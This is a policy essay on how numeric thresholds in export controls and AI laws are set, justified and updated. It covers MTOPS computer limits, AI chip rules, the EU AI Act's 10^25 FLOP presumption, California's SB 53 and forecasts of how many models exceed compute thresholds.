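In November 1997 Congress required exporters to tell the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a country of concern. If the Defense, Energy or State Department objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The president could raise this level only by sending Congress a report and then waiting 180 days. The report had to cover whether other countries sold comparable computers, all the military uses of computers at the new level, and what those uses would mean for national security.

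Computers improving by 83 percent a year gain about 35 percent during a 180-day wait for a new notification level. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) raised the licence limit to 28,000 MTOPS at once in October 2000, but the notification level had to stay at 12,500 until 26 February 2001. Before that date, the government raised the licence limit again. Congress had meanwhile shortened the wait to 60 days, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) set the notification level at 85,000 from 20 March, so the 28,000 level applied for only 22 days after its six-month wait.

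### Increases without good evidence

GAO reviewed the presidents' reports and repeatedly found them inadequate. In 1999 it could not assess the case for the new levels, and it found that the report implied more foreign competition than the evidence supported. The 2000 reports covered only some of the military uses and did not explain how those uses would affect national security, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000).

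More fundamentally, the same review found that a licence requirement for single fast machines couldn't stop anyone from connecting many ordinary computers into a cluster. People had built clusters from readily available parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit. Staff at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory pointed out, however, that a cluster is harder to run than to build.

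Three weeks later the government announced the increase to 85,000 MTOPS and gave clustering as one reason. This was a better argument than foreign competition, but GAO objected in *Export Controls* (2001) that the president's report still did not cover all the military uses or their effect on security.

The increase to 190,000 had the weakest support. The president's report said that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available in early 2002, and named ten companies that would make them. GAO contacted all ten companies for *Export Controls* (2002). Only Unisys was producing such a server, and some of the others had no plans to, partly because they saw no market for such powerful machines. The review had begun with a letter from a coalition of computer companies. Commerce had not done its own study of foreign supply, and its officials said the industry had made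 its case informally.

The State Department accepted some of these criticisms but answered that the main conclusion stood because clustering had made the limit pointless. However, a Defense Department analysis from October 2001 found that a cluster could not match a single high-performance machine. The president's report should have addressed this conflict.

A court struck down 428 new limits from the workplace safety agency OSHA for lack of evidence, but poor evidence did not stop the government from raising the export limit. Export rules count as military and foreign affairs, so the government did not have to propose them in public first. The president had to send Congress a report and wait, but the increase did not depend on the report's quality. As a result, the limit kept up with the technology better than OSHA's limits kept up with the science. The government could also double a national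 security threshold based on an industry's sales forecast.

### A new measure in 2006

By 2006 the unit itself had become misleading. Cheap processors had gained instructions for sound and video, and the formula counted these operations too, overstating a computer's usefulness for science by up to a factor of two, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The formula also ranked clusters of ordinary chips alongside vector supercomputers, specialised machines that mattered far more to the military.

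The replacement, *adjusted peak performance*, counts only 64-bit or longer floating-point calculations and gives vector processors more weight:

adjusted peak performance = 0.9 × vector speed + 0.3 × other speed

The limit is measured in weighted teraflops. A teraflop is a trillion floating-point operations per second. Under the new limit of 0.75, a vector machine needed a licence above about 0.83 teraflops and any other computer above 2.5. The government explained the number partly by what its own laboratories used and partly by the clusters China had already built, which is close to the two-bound test. It expected licence applications to fall by 90 percent, or six applications over six months.

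Lower limits in the same regulations had received far less attention. Sales to some users in countries that supported terrorism required advance notice to Congress, with an exemption for computers of 500 MTOPS or less. Officials had "repeatedly overlooked" this figure while raising the main limit, and by 2006 no controlled computer was that slow, so they deleted it. Another control began at 6 MTOPS, about the speed of an Intel 386, a processor from 1985. Officials converted this limit by calculating the 386's score under the new formula and rounding up, which kept the limit at about the speed of a 386.

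GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold Does Not Fully* (2006) found that the president's report justifying the threshold again failed to meet all three of Congress's requirements. Later revisions were slower. Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* reports that governments agreed on another increase in December 2009, but the president's report on it did not reach Congress until February 2011.

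### Chip limits since 2022

The United States had raised its older limits as the technology improved. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the country had to keep as large a lead as possible. A fixed limit suits that aim because buyers held to it fall further behind as chips improve elsewhere.

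The next month, Commerce began to require a licence for selling advanced AI chips to China. A chip's score was its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it was working with. A chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scored 312 × 16 = 4,992. It also met the data-exchange condition and therefore needed a licence. Nvidia then sold China the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second.

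In October 2023 Commerce dropped the condition on data exchange. It also added a measure of density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips instead. Among other things, the new rule covered chips with a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368 with a density of about 2.9.

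The H20 had faster memory than Nvidia's much more powerful H100. The score did not measure memory speed, which matters a great deal when people run a finished model. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 as well, then relented that summer. In January 2026 Commerce went further and agreed to consider sales to China case by case for chips scoring below 21,000, if their memory was also below a set speed. That includes the H200, which scores about 15,800. The old number still determined who had to apply for a licence, but applications now had a real chance of approval.

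The two-bound test is inconclusive for these chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C scores roughly 12,000 by outside estimates, so China can make a chip well above the 4,800 line. But training a large model takes tens of thousands of chips, and Huawei has struggled to make enough. Goodman and colleagues asked how fast a computer a country could get, but for AI the lower bound also has to account for how many chips it could get.

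### The 2025 rule on model weights

In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which extended export controls from chips to model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The framework would have required a licence to send abroad the weights of any model trained with at least 10^26 operations, unless the developer had published them. It included exceptions for companies from the United States and 18 close allies.

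The rule also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one. There is little point in blocking the export of a model when foreigners can download a better one for free. This exemption serves as the lower bound of the two-bound test, and it rises automatically as open models improve.

The exemption would have changed nothing at first. The largest well-known open model, Llama 3.1 405B, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, so any closed model it could exempt was probably already below the 10^26 cutoff. The exemption would have mattered more as more models passed the cutoff. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted two public models above 10^26 in April 2025 and forecast between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028. Commerce could have changed the cutoff, but each stronger open model would also have freed some closed models from control without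 any decision by officials.

Such an exemption needs a definition of "powerful", and the obvious measures, training compute and ability, now give different results. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took only about 10^25 operations to train. Using it as the benchmark would exempt nothing above the 10^26 cutoff if power means compute, but would probably exempt Grok-3 if power means ability, because Grok-3 came out over a year earlier, even though it took more than ten times as much compute. The exemption also gives outsiders some control over what the rule covers. A Chinese company could free a group of American models from export control by publishing a better one, though restricting those models would by then protect little.

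On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the duties were due to begin, Commerce announced that it was withdrawing the framework and would not enforce it, so none of this was ever tried. It objected that the rule burdened American companies and gave dozens of friendly countries a lower status, and it promised a replacement. The performance limits on chips stayed in place, but the United States was left with no export limit based on a model's training compute. Weights were again subject only to more general rules, such as the one requiring a licence when an exporter knows that a product will help someone build weapons of mass destruction.

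### Differences from AI safety laws

Export limits restrict trade in machines and weights, whereas AI safety laws place duties on developers, so the lower bound doesn't carry over directly. Refusing to sell China a fast American computer achieves little if it can buy one elsewhere. But a developer's safety tests can still prevent harm from its own model even if a rival abroad does no testing. Availability still matters for safety laws when a better open model is already in circulation, because a weaker one then adds little danger and a lawmaker might reasonably ask less of its developer.

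The upper bound carries over better to triggers for AI safety duties. Such a trigger should be set below the compute needed for a model that could do serious harm, and lowered if better methods reduce that amount.

Mistakes are also harder to undo in export control than in safety law. If the government sets an export limit too high, the machine or the weights leave the country and nobody can recover them. If a safety law's threshold is too high, lawmakers can lower it and the duties can begin the following year, though nobody can recover any weights the developer has published in the meantime.

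## The numeric triggers in AI laws and who may change them

The people who wrote the AI laws of the past three years mostly expected their numbers to go out of date, but they disagreed about who should update them. In the EU, the Commission can amend the main compute threshold without a new law. In California, a state agency recommends changes every year, but only the legislature can make them.

| Law | Number | Main duties above it | Who may change it |
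|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents | The Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object |
| EU guidelines, July 2025 | More than 10^23 FLOP, for models that generate language, or images or video from text | Document the model, adopt a copyright policy, summarise the training data | The Commission |
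| US executive order, October 2023 (revoked) | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training and safety tests to the government | The Commerce Department |
| California's SB 53, lower tier | More than 10^26 operations | Publish a short report on each new model, report critical incidents | The legislature, after yearly advice |
| California's SB 53, upper tier | The same, plus annual revenue above $500 million | Also publish and follow a safety framework | The legislature, after yearly advice |
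| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | More than 10^26 operations and $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | The legislature |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | More than 10^26 operations and $500 million | Similar, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | The legislature |

### The European presumption

The AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (European Commission, *Article 51*). The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

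The Act defines "high-impact" capabilities relative to the most advanced models, but its numeric threshold is fixed, so the threshold fits the definition less well as the field advances. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that "high-impact" does not refer to a fixed level of capability. A model that ranked among the best in 2023 may be ordinary today, yet it is still above the 10^25 threshold. The Commission therefore has to keep raising the threshold to follow the Act's definition.

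The explanatory text is less clear about whether the threshold should rise or fall. The European Commission's *Recital 111* describes 10^25 as an "initial threshold" that should change with the technology, for example as algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. More efficient hardware makes computing cheaper, which is a reason to raise the threshold, but better algorithms, taken alone, are a reason to lower it.

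Changing the AI Act generally takes the full legislative procedure, but this threshold is one of the exceptions, according to the European Commission's answers to common questions. The Commission can amend the number by *delegated act*, a measure it adopts under authority granted in the law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2014 that the EPA had no such power over its 250-ton limit.

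Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds "when necessary" to keep them in line with the state of the art. But it sets no date, whereas US law requires a review of air-quality standards every five years. Anyone who sued the Commission for inaction would have to prove that a change was necessary, which is much harder than proving that a deadline has passed.

### Contesting the presumption, and designation

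A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once its model has crossed the threshold, or once it knows that the model will. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total training compute before pre-training starts. If the estimate is below 10^25 floating-point operations, they have to keep tracking the total afterwards.

The provider may argue in its notification that the model is an exception. It bears the burden of proof, and can submit benchmark results or forecasts along with details of the model's size, data and training. Promises of safety measures won't help, because the Commission regards those as managing the risk, not as evidence that there is none. The duties continue until the Commission tells the provider that it agrees.

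The company behind Ling-2.5-1T would have a decent case. By the usual estimate, its model is only about 10 percent over the compute threshold, and the Commission takes the size of the excess into account. The company could also point out that stronger models, probably including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, took less compute.

As the training compute of the best models rises further above 10^25 FLOP, more providers will be able to argue this way. The Commission could keep the threshold and excuse weaker models one at a time. That would lose much of the benefit of having a number, because each decision requires evidence, written reasons and, if the Commission intends to refuse, a hearing. It would also put the burden of an outdated threshold on developers who have only just crossed it, who are likely to be the smaller ones.

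The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the line, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the size and quality of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. V4-Pro would be an obvious candidate. Designation takes effect only when the Commission informs the provider, whereas a provider whose model crosses 10^25 has duties from that moment. A designated provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

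Article 51 also allows the Commission to add benchmarks to the compute test. Until it does, a provider in practice has to notify the Commission only if its model meets the compute test.

### The 10^23 indicator

The Commission uses a lower number to help decide which models count as general-purpose. The Act defines these models in words, as ones that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission added an indicator of more than 10^23 FLOP for models that generate language or turn text into images or video.

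It derived the figure from a recital of the Act that treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on a large amount of data. By the 6ND formula, 10^23 FLOP is enough to train a billion-parameter model on about 17 trillion tokens, roughly half as many as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro.

The Commission's April 2025 consultation draft set the figure at 10^22, enough for 1.7 trillion tokens. By July the Commission had raised it to 10^23. It explained in a footnote that the draft's examples had included several models below 10^23 that academics and non-profit groups had built purely for research, and that these did not represent the models the Act should cover. The revision took less than three months and needed only a better list of examples, with no new science. The figure was still 10^23 a year later, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

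The Commission could move this quickly because the guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The indicator also has exceptions in both directions. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe, and a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is general-purpose if it is good at many different tasks. A mistake in a non-binding number like this does less harm than a mistake in a binding one.

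The guidelines also include a relative threshold. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

### No amendment since April 2026

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July 2025, in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, that France and Germany had pushed the Commission to raise the 10^25 threshold and spare their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief the member states in September and preferred to keep the question out of its wider package for simplifying EU digital law.

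In February 2026 an internal list of the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the compute threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Work on the criteria for systemic risk had a lower priority. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one.

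The Commission does not appear to have acted since. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, published answers to questions about the threshold, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter's *The August Countdown*, but these only explained the existing number. The simplification law, which took effect in July, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change the 10^25 threshold. On 2 August the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists no new threshold.

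The US Treasury had the same freedom to change its $10,000 figure and left it alone for fifty years. The Act has been in force only since August 2024, so the Commission's record is too short for a fair comparison. Still, that record shows that the power to change a number quickly doesn't guarantee a quick change, even when governments and experts ask for one. Timing may have played a part, because a higher threshold adopted this spring would have freed some companies from their duties just before the Commission could enforce them.

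### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

The European Commission has said what the 10^25 FLOP threshold is for, but has not published how it derived the number. The *General FAQ* says the threshold should capture the most advanced models, and that training a model with that much compute costs tens of millions of euros. When negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, the Commission said the threshold covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

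The negotiators probably looked at the largest models of the day and chose the nearest power of ten below them, 10^25. Their reasons for choosing it over 5 × 10^24 or 2 × 10^25 are undocumented. The detailed technical work came later. The Commission's research centre was still studying how to classify models when the Commission published its FAQ, and Erben and colleagues recommended 10^26 only in 2025.

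That higher figure had entered American policy in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations. No publicly known model had reached that level. The order also required the Commerce Department to write its own technical definition and update it regularly, with 10^26 applying in the meantime. The drafters don't seem to have published their reasons for choosing 10^26. Estimates for GPT-4 suggest it was a sensible choice if they wanted to cover the next generation of models and spare every existing one.

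The order set a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA and proteins. These models are far smaller than language models, and officials feared they could help someone design a pathogen. Epoch AI soon estimated that a Chinese protein model, xTrimoPGLM, had already used about six times that much compute. The reason for choosing 10^23 is also undocumented. The number happens to match the Commission's indicator for general-purpose models, but the two are otherwise unrelated.

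Commerce proposed a reporting rule in 2024 but never finished it, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The number survived because states copied it. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model by "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", the order's own phrase. New York and Illinois then followed California in using the same number.

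The number's use changed over time, as it did with the one-in-a-million cancer risk. In 2023 no model was known to exceed it, and its purpose was to ensure that the government learned of any that did. By the time SB 53 took effect in January 2026, companies had released models above it, and it was used to determine who had to publish reports.

### How California moved the decision to its legislature

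California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It would have let state officials change the compute figure by regulation from 2027 and indexed the $100 million to consumer prices. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, writing that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself".

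Its successor, SB 53, at first had a strong mechanism for doing so. *SB 53* (2025), a July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a version of the bill that defined a "large developer" as anyone who had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. From January 2027, the state's Attorney General could replace that definition by regulation and was to revisit it every year. If the Attorney General did nothing, the 10^26 threshold would remain.

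The Attorney General could not extend the law to developers that were poorly funded or well behind the frontier, even after finding that they might cause a catastrophe. In that case, the Attorney General had to send the legislature a proposal and wait for a new law. The committee also added a $100 million revenue test to avoid overburdening small start-ups.

A second analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the changes made to the bill by September and attributes them to "opposition concerns". The amendments replaced the Attorney General's power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology. They raised the revenue threshold to $500 million and required only a simpler published report from developers below it. They also dropped the independent audits planned from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.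 Several industry groups still opposed the bill or wanted more amendments, while Anthropic supported it. Newsom signed it in September.

There was a reasonable case for taking the power away from the Attorney General, who also enforces the law and would have been choosing whom to enforce it against. A company planning a training run might also have worried that next year's regulation would cover the run. But the legislature could have met the first objection by giving the power to a separate rulemaking agency, and the second by requiring a year's notice. It kept the decision for itself, so every change now needs a bill that opponents can amend or block. This is a smaller obstacle than the one facing the Clean Air Act's limits, because California's legislature meets every year and took only a few months to rewrite SB 53. A bill that changes one number is also easier to pass than one that overhauls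 a whole statute.

### The yearly recommendations

The law gives the California Department of Technology three definitions to review. "Frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier of development, "frontier developer" to developers who are at the frontier themselves, and "large frontier developer" to those with ample resources. As in the EU, the aim moves with the field while the number stays put. The department has to consider:

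- similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules, adopting a federal definition where it is consistent with the law's purposes
- the views of academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies
- whether developers can tell, before training or releasing a model, that the law will cover them
- how complicated it is to work out who is covered
- whether outsiders can check the answer

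The July text gave the Attorney General nearly the same list, but it only required taking federal thresholds into account. The final law requires the department to align with them. If Congress adopted its own threshold, the department would probably have to recommend it.

The last three criteria favour simple numbers that developers know early and others can verify. Compute is simple and known early, and moderately easy to verify, while test results come too late to give developers early notice. None of the criteria covers how dangerous the models above and below the threshold are, but the department may consider this because its advice must serve the law's purposes.

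The first report is due on 1 January 2027. The department accepted public comments until 1 June 2026. In August, the state's register of agency reports (State of California, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*) listed due dates every January until 2039 but no reports yet. The legislature doesn't have to respond to the reports.

The recommendations can cover the revenue figure, which matters because SB 53 does not index it to inflation. At 3 percent inflation, $500 million will be worth about $372 million in today's money after ten years. New York's and Illinois's figures appear to be fixed too. For now, inflation matters much less than the industry's growth, since a successful AI start-up can go from almost no revenue to $500 million within a few years.

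### Revenue or compute

Guido Appenzeller and Matt Perault (2025) argue in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* that training cost and compute are bad ways to separate small companies from large ones, because a start-up may have to spend heavily on training before it has any customers. A company with high revenue, by contrast, can afford lawyers and auditors. Appenzeller and Perault work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and so has a direct interest in who is exempt.

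Part of Appenzeller and Perault's argument is about which costs to attribute to a model. DeepSeek built one of its small models by fine-tuning Meta's Llama on reasoning examples generated by another DeepSeek model. They estimate that the final training run cost less than $1,000, while all the research behind the models involved cost close to $1 billion. A law with a $100 million cost threshold would have to specify which of these figures counts. New York's legislature faced this problem in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that relied on compute costs above $100 million. That December, the legislature and the governor agreed on amendments that replaced the cost test with California's revenue figure.

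The objection is weaker against a well-drafted compute threshold. A company counts as a frontier developer under SB 53 only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on a model, so a start-up that fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model doesn't qualify. The EU's one-third rule also spares companies that make small modifications.

Appenzeller and Perault also argue that compute thresholds go out of date quickly, and they doubt that regulators can keep up. In 2023 the campaign group Pause AI proposed requiring government approval for models with more than a billion parameters, and two years later most commercial models were larger than that. But their objection applies to any fixed number in a fast-growing industry, and a revenue threshold of $500 million will go out of date too.

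Revenue has a more basic weakness: it doesn't measure danger, and it is not a very reliable measure of the ability to pay. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised billions of dollars by 2025 without selling anything, so it could have afforded to write a safety framework. A developer that publishes its model's weights for free, or uses a powerful model only internally, may also have little revenue. Spending on AI research is a better measure for identifying well-resourced developers. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan suggested a trigger of this kind in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment.

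A high revenue threshold can exempt the companies that build the most capable models. Appenzeller and Perault mention a Texas proposal with a $100 billion threshold, which would have exempted OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, when each had revenue below $20 billion.

Compute is still the better first filter for models, but a law can reasonably use revenue to set how much paperwork a covered developer has to do. SB 53 takes roughly this approach, requiring incident reports from every developer above 10^26 operations but safety frameworks only from those with more than $500 million in revenue. A start-up below the revenue line is unlikely to limit its sales to avoid the extra duties, since writing a framework costs little compared with $500 million.

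The arrangement fails when a developer with little revenue builds one of the most dangerous models. The developer would have to report a critical incident to California within 15 days, but would have had no duty to publish a plan for preventing it. In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies may come to pose a catastrophic risk, and that another law may then be necessary.

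## How the effect of a fixed compute threshold changes

GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, so the EU's threshold of 10^25 was then about half the compute of a frontier training run. To preserve the threshold's effect, a lawmaker could raise it to stay at half the compute of the largest runs, or lower it to keep covering models as capable as those just above it in 2023.

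Both corrections are easy to write down:

threshold that keeps its place = 10^25 × g^t

threshold that keeps its capability level = 10^25 ÷ a^t

Here t is the number of years, g is the yearly growth in the compute of the largest runs, and a is the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year.

A common estimate when the AI Act was new was that frontier compute grew 4.5-fold a year. At that rate, the largest runs would be 4.5^3, or about 91, times as large after three years, and a fixed threshold that started at 50 percent of the frontier would fall to about 0.5 percent. A common estimate for efficiency was that the compute needed for a given capability halved every eight months, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) converts to a 2.83-fold fall each year. At that rate, the same capability would need about one twenty-third of the compute after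 three years.

The two answers differ much more under the latest estimates. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, estimates that frontier training compute grows 5-fold a year, with a range of 4 to 6. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 Epoch AI essay by the researcher Anson Ho, gives a best guess that efficiency gains cut the compute needed for a given capability 10-fold each year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50.

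| Goal | Yearly rate | Change over three years | Resulting threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep its place, older rate | 4.5 | Raise 91-fold | 9.1 × 10^26 |
| Keep its place, latest rate | 5 (4 to 6) | Raise 125-fold (64 to 216) | 1.25 × 10^27 |
| Keep its capability level, older rate | 2.83 | Lower 23-fold | 4.4 × 10^23 |
| Keep its capability level, latest rate | 10 (2 to 50) | Lower 1,000-fold (8 to 125,000) | 10^22 |

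The ranges of these estimates matter more than their midpoints. A regulator can raise the threshold to follow the frontier with a tolerable error, because the highest plausible increase is about three times the lowest. But nobody can yet calculate the threshold that would hold capability constant, because the largest plausible reduction is more than 15,000 times the smallest.

The largest known training run is smaller than the growth trend implies. It is the run for xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The EU threshold is 2 percent of that, compared with the 0.4 percent that the trend implies, and raising it to half of Grok 4's compute would take only a 25-fold increase. Developers may have done larger runs without disclosing them, but the trend may also have slowed. Ho observes that capabilities improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth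 in training compute.

Growth in frontier training compute could slow further. According to Epoch AI, the length of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and developers are on course to reach that length around 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer, compute that had been growing 5-fold a year would grow roughly 3.6-fold, or 46-fold over three years instead of 125-fold. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips.

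### How fast the compute for a given capability falls

One way to estimate how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls is to fit a line through models that reached that capability with less and less compute. The line can be very misleading, because few models sit at any one level of capability and some developers are more efficient than others. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Treating that difference as one month of progress would imply that the compute needed falls by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, each year.

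The training compute needed to reach a given capability falls each year, but published estimates of how fast vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of 2- to 6-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds falls of 2- to 400-fold, with a median of about 10, by comparing pairs of models directly, a method it calls "quite unreliable". *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3-fold from the falling price of running open models, which is only indirect evidence about training. The high end comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group focused on the dangers of advanced AI. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the requirement halves every two months.

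The high figure is hard to use in a three-year projection. At 60-fold a year, the training compute needed would fall from 10^25 operations to about 4.6 × 10^19. A single Nvidia A100 chip at full speed performs that many in under two days, so anyone with one chip could train a rival to the best models of 2023. Even the 10-fold guess looks high for broad ability. It gives 10^22 operations, an amount suited to training a model of about a billion parameters. Erben and colleagues describe a model of about that size whose score on a school mathematics test rose from 45 to 68 percent after a little extra training. But small models still seem to lack the larger ones' ability to reason across different subjects.

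Ho concedes that the best guess might change from one day to the next. A stronger reason for caution is that much of the measured gain probably comes from better training data, some of it written by larger models. In *distillation*, a small model learns to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's ability with 3 percent of the compute, but only because someone had already trained the larger model.

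Efficiency gains may also depend on scale. Ho cites experiments from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* in which a modern transformer, the network design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in runs of about 10^15 operations, and 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds, a gain measured on large runs overstates the gain on small ones, and a threshold lowered by the full amount would be too low. However, the experiments used very little compute, and the study extrapolates from them across five orders of magnitude.

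A practical objection to lowering the threshold to 10^22 is that it would catch academic research models, which is why the Commission abandoned that figure in its 2025 guidelines.

### Forecasts and counts of covered models

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will exceed each threshold from the world's supply of AI computing, which they assume grows about 4.1-fold a year. They also assume that training released models takes 40 percent of that supply in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. They then divide this training share among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023, and draw models at random until each size's share is used up.

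In that pattern, models ten times as large receive about ten times as much compute in total. Each one also uses ten times as much, so every factor of ten in size contains a similar number of models, about 15 a year near the frontier. As the frontier rises, more of these factors of ten lie above a fixed threshold, so more models are added above it each year. In 2025 the largest runs were about one and a half factors of ten above 10^25, which gives some 22 new models that year. If the frontier rises by another 0.6 of a factor of ten each year, 2028 alone adds about 50. The new models from 2025 through 2028, plus the 20 or so from before 2025, total roughly 165, which is also the study's median.

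| Source | Date | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, count | Mid-2025 | 33, and up to 22 more | 2 |
| Erben and colleagues, forecast | August 2025 to August 2026 | 25 to 2,007 | – |
| Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), forecast | Start of 2027 | – | About 30 (10 to 80) |
| Kumar and Manning, forecast | End of 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |

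The range in Erben and colleagues' forecast runs from the lowest value for any of three dates to the highest, so it slightly overstates the uncertainty, but it is still too wide for planning. If one reviewer can examine five models a year, the Commission would need 5 reviewers at the low end and about 400 at the high end. The actual count for mid-2025 was close to the bottom of the range. That count can't be used to test the forecasts for later dates, because Epoch AI's list stops before Grok 4.

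The count is largely an estimate. Epoch AI labels only 9 of the 33 entries "high-precision". When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI often infers the compute from benchmark scores. In a test on models whose compute was known, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It put the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold of 10^25, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. Of the two entries above 10^26, the estimate for Grok-3 is fairly certain, but Claude Opus 4's compute could be anywhere from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

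Counts of this kind also get less complete as a threshold falls behind the frontier, because researchers document ordinary models less carefully than record-breaking ones. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 by May 2025, but its forecasting data included only the 156 it classed as "notable". The counts could also be too high, because some listed models may never be sold in Europe and the Act may not treat video generators as general-purpose models. So the number of models above 10^25 is only a rough guide to the number the AI Office would have to supervise.

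### What the compute figure leaves out

The 6ND formula works well when a developer trains a model once on a fixed body of text. It fits newer methods badly because they use much of their compute before or after the step that the formula measures.

In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. Producing the attempts can take far more compute than learning from them. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move and 10^11 to learn from it, so counting only the learning would miss 99.8 percent of the compute. They would count the compute used to produce such attempts, because the attempts depend on the model's current state and have little value for training anything else.

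They would leave out the compute used to generate *synthetic data*, meaning text that another model has written, as long as other developers could reuse the data. Such text resembles any other dataset, and an auditor often can't tell which model wrote it. The rule is sensible for measurement, but it conflicts with the AI Act's explanatory text, which lists the generation of synthetic data among the activities to count. It also lets a developer train a small model on a huge model's output and report only the compute used to train the small one.

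Reuse of earlier models raises a similar problem. If a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 operations, into one, the total could be 10^26, the sum of the operations used to train them, or 10^25, because ten similar models joined together aren't ten times as capable. Erben and colleagues suggest counting only the largest model, but admit that a developer could exploit this by attaching many slightly smaller ones.

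The figure also leaves out the compute used to run the finished model. By the usual rule of two operations per active parameter for each token, DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses about 10^14 operations for a 1,000-token answer and about 10^16 if it first reasons for 100,000 tokens. Both amounts are negligible next to its training compute, which is the same in either case, but the model may solve a problem with the extra reasoning that it couldn't solve without it.

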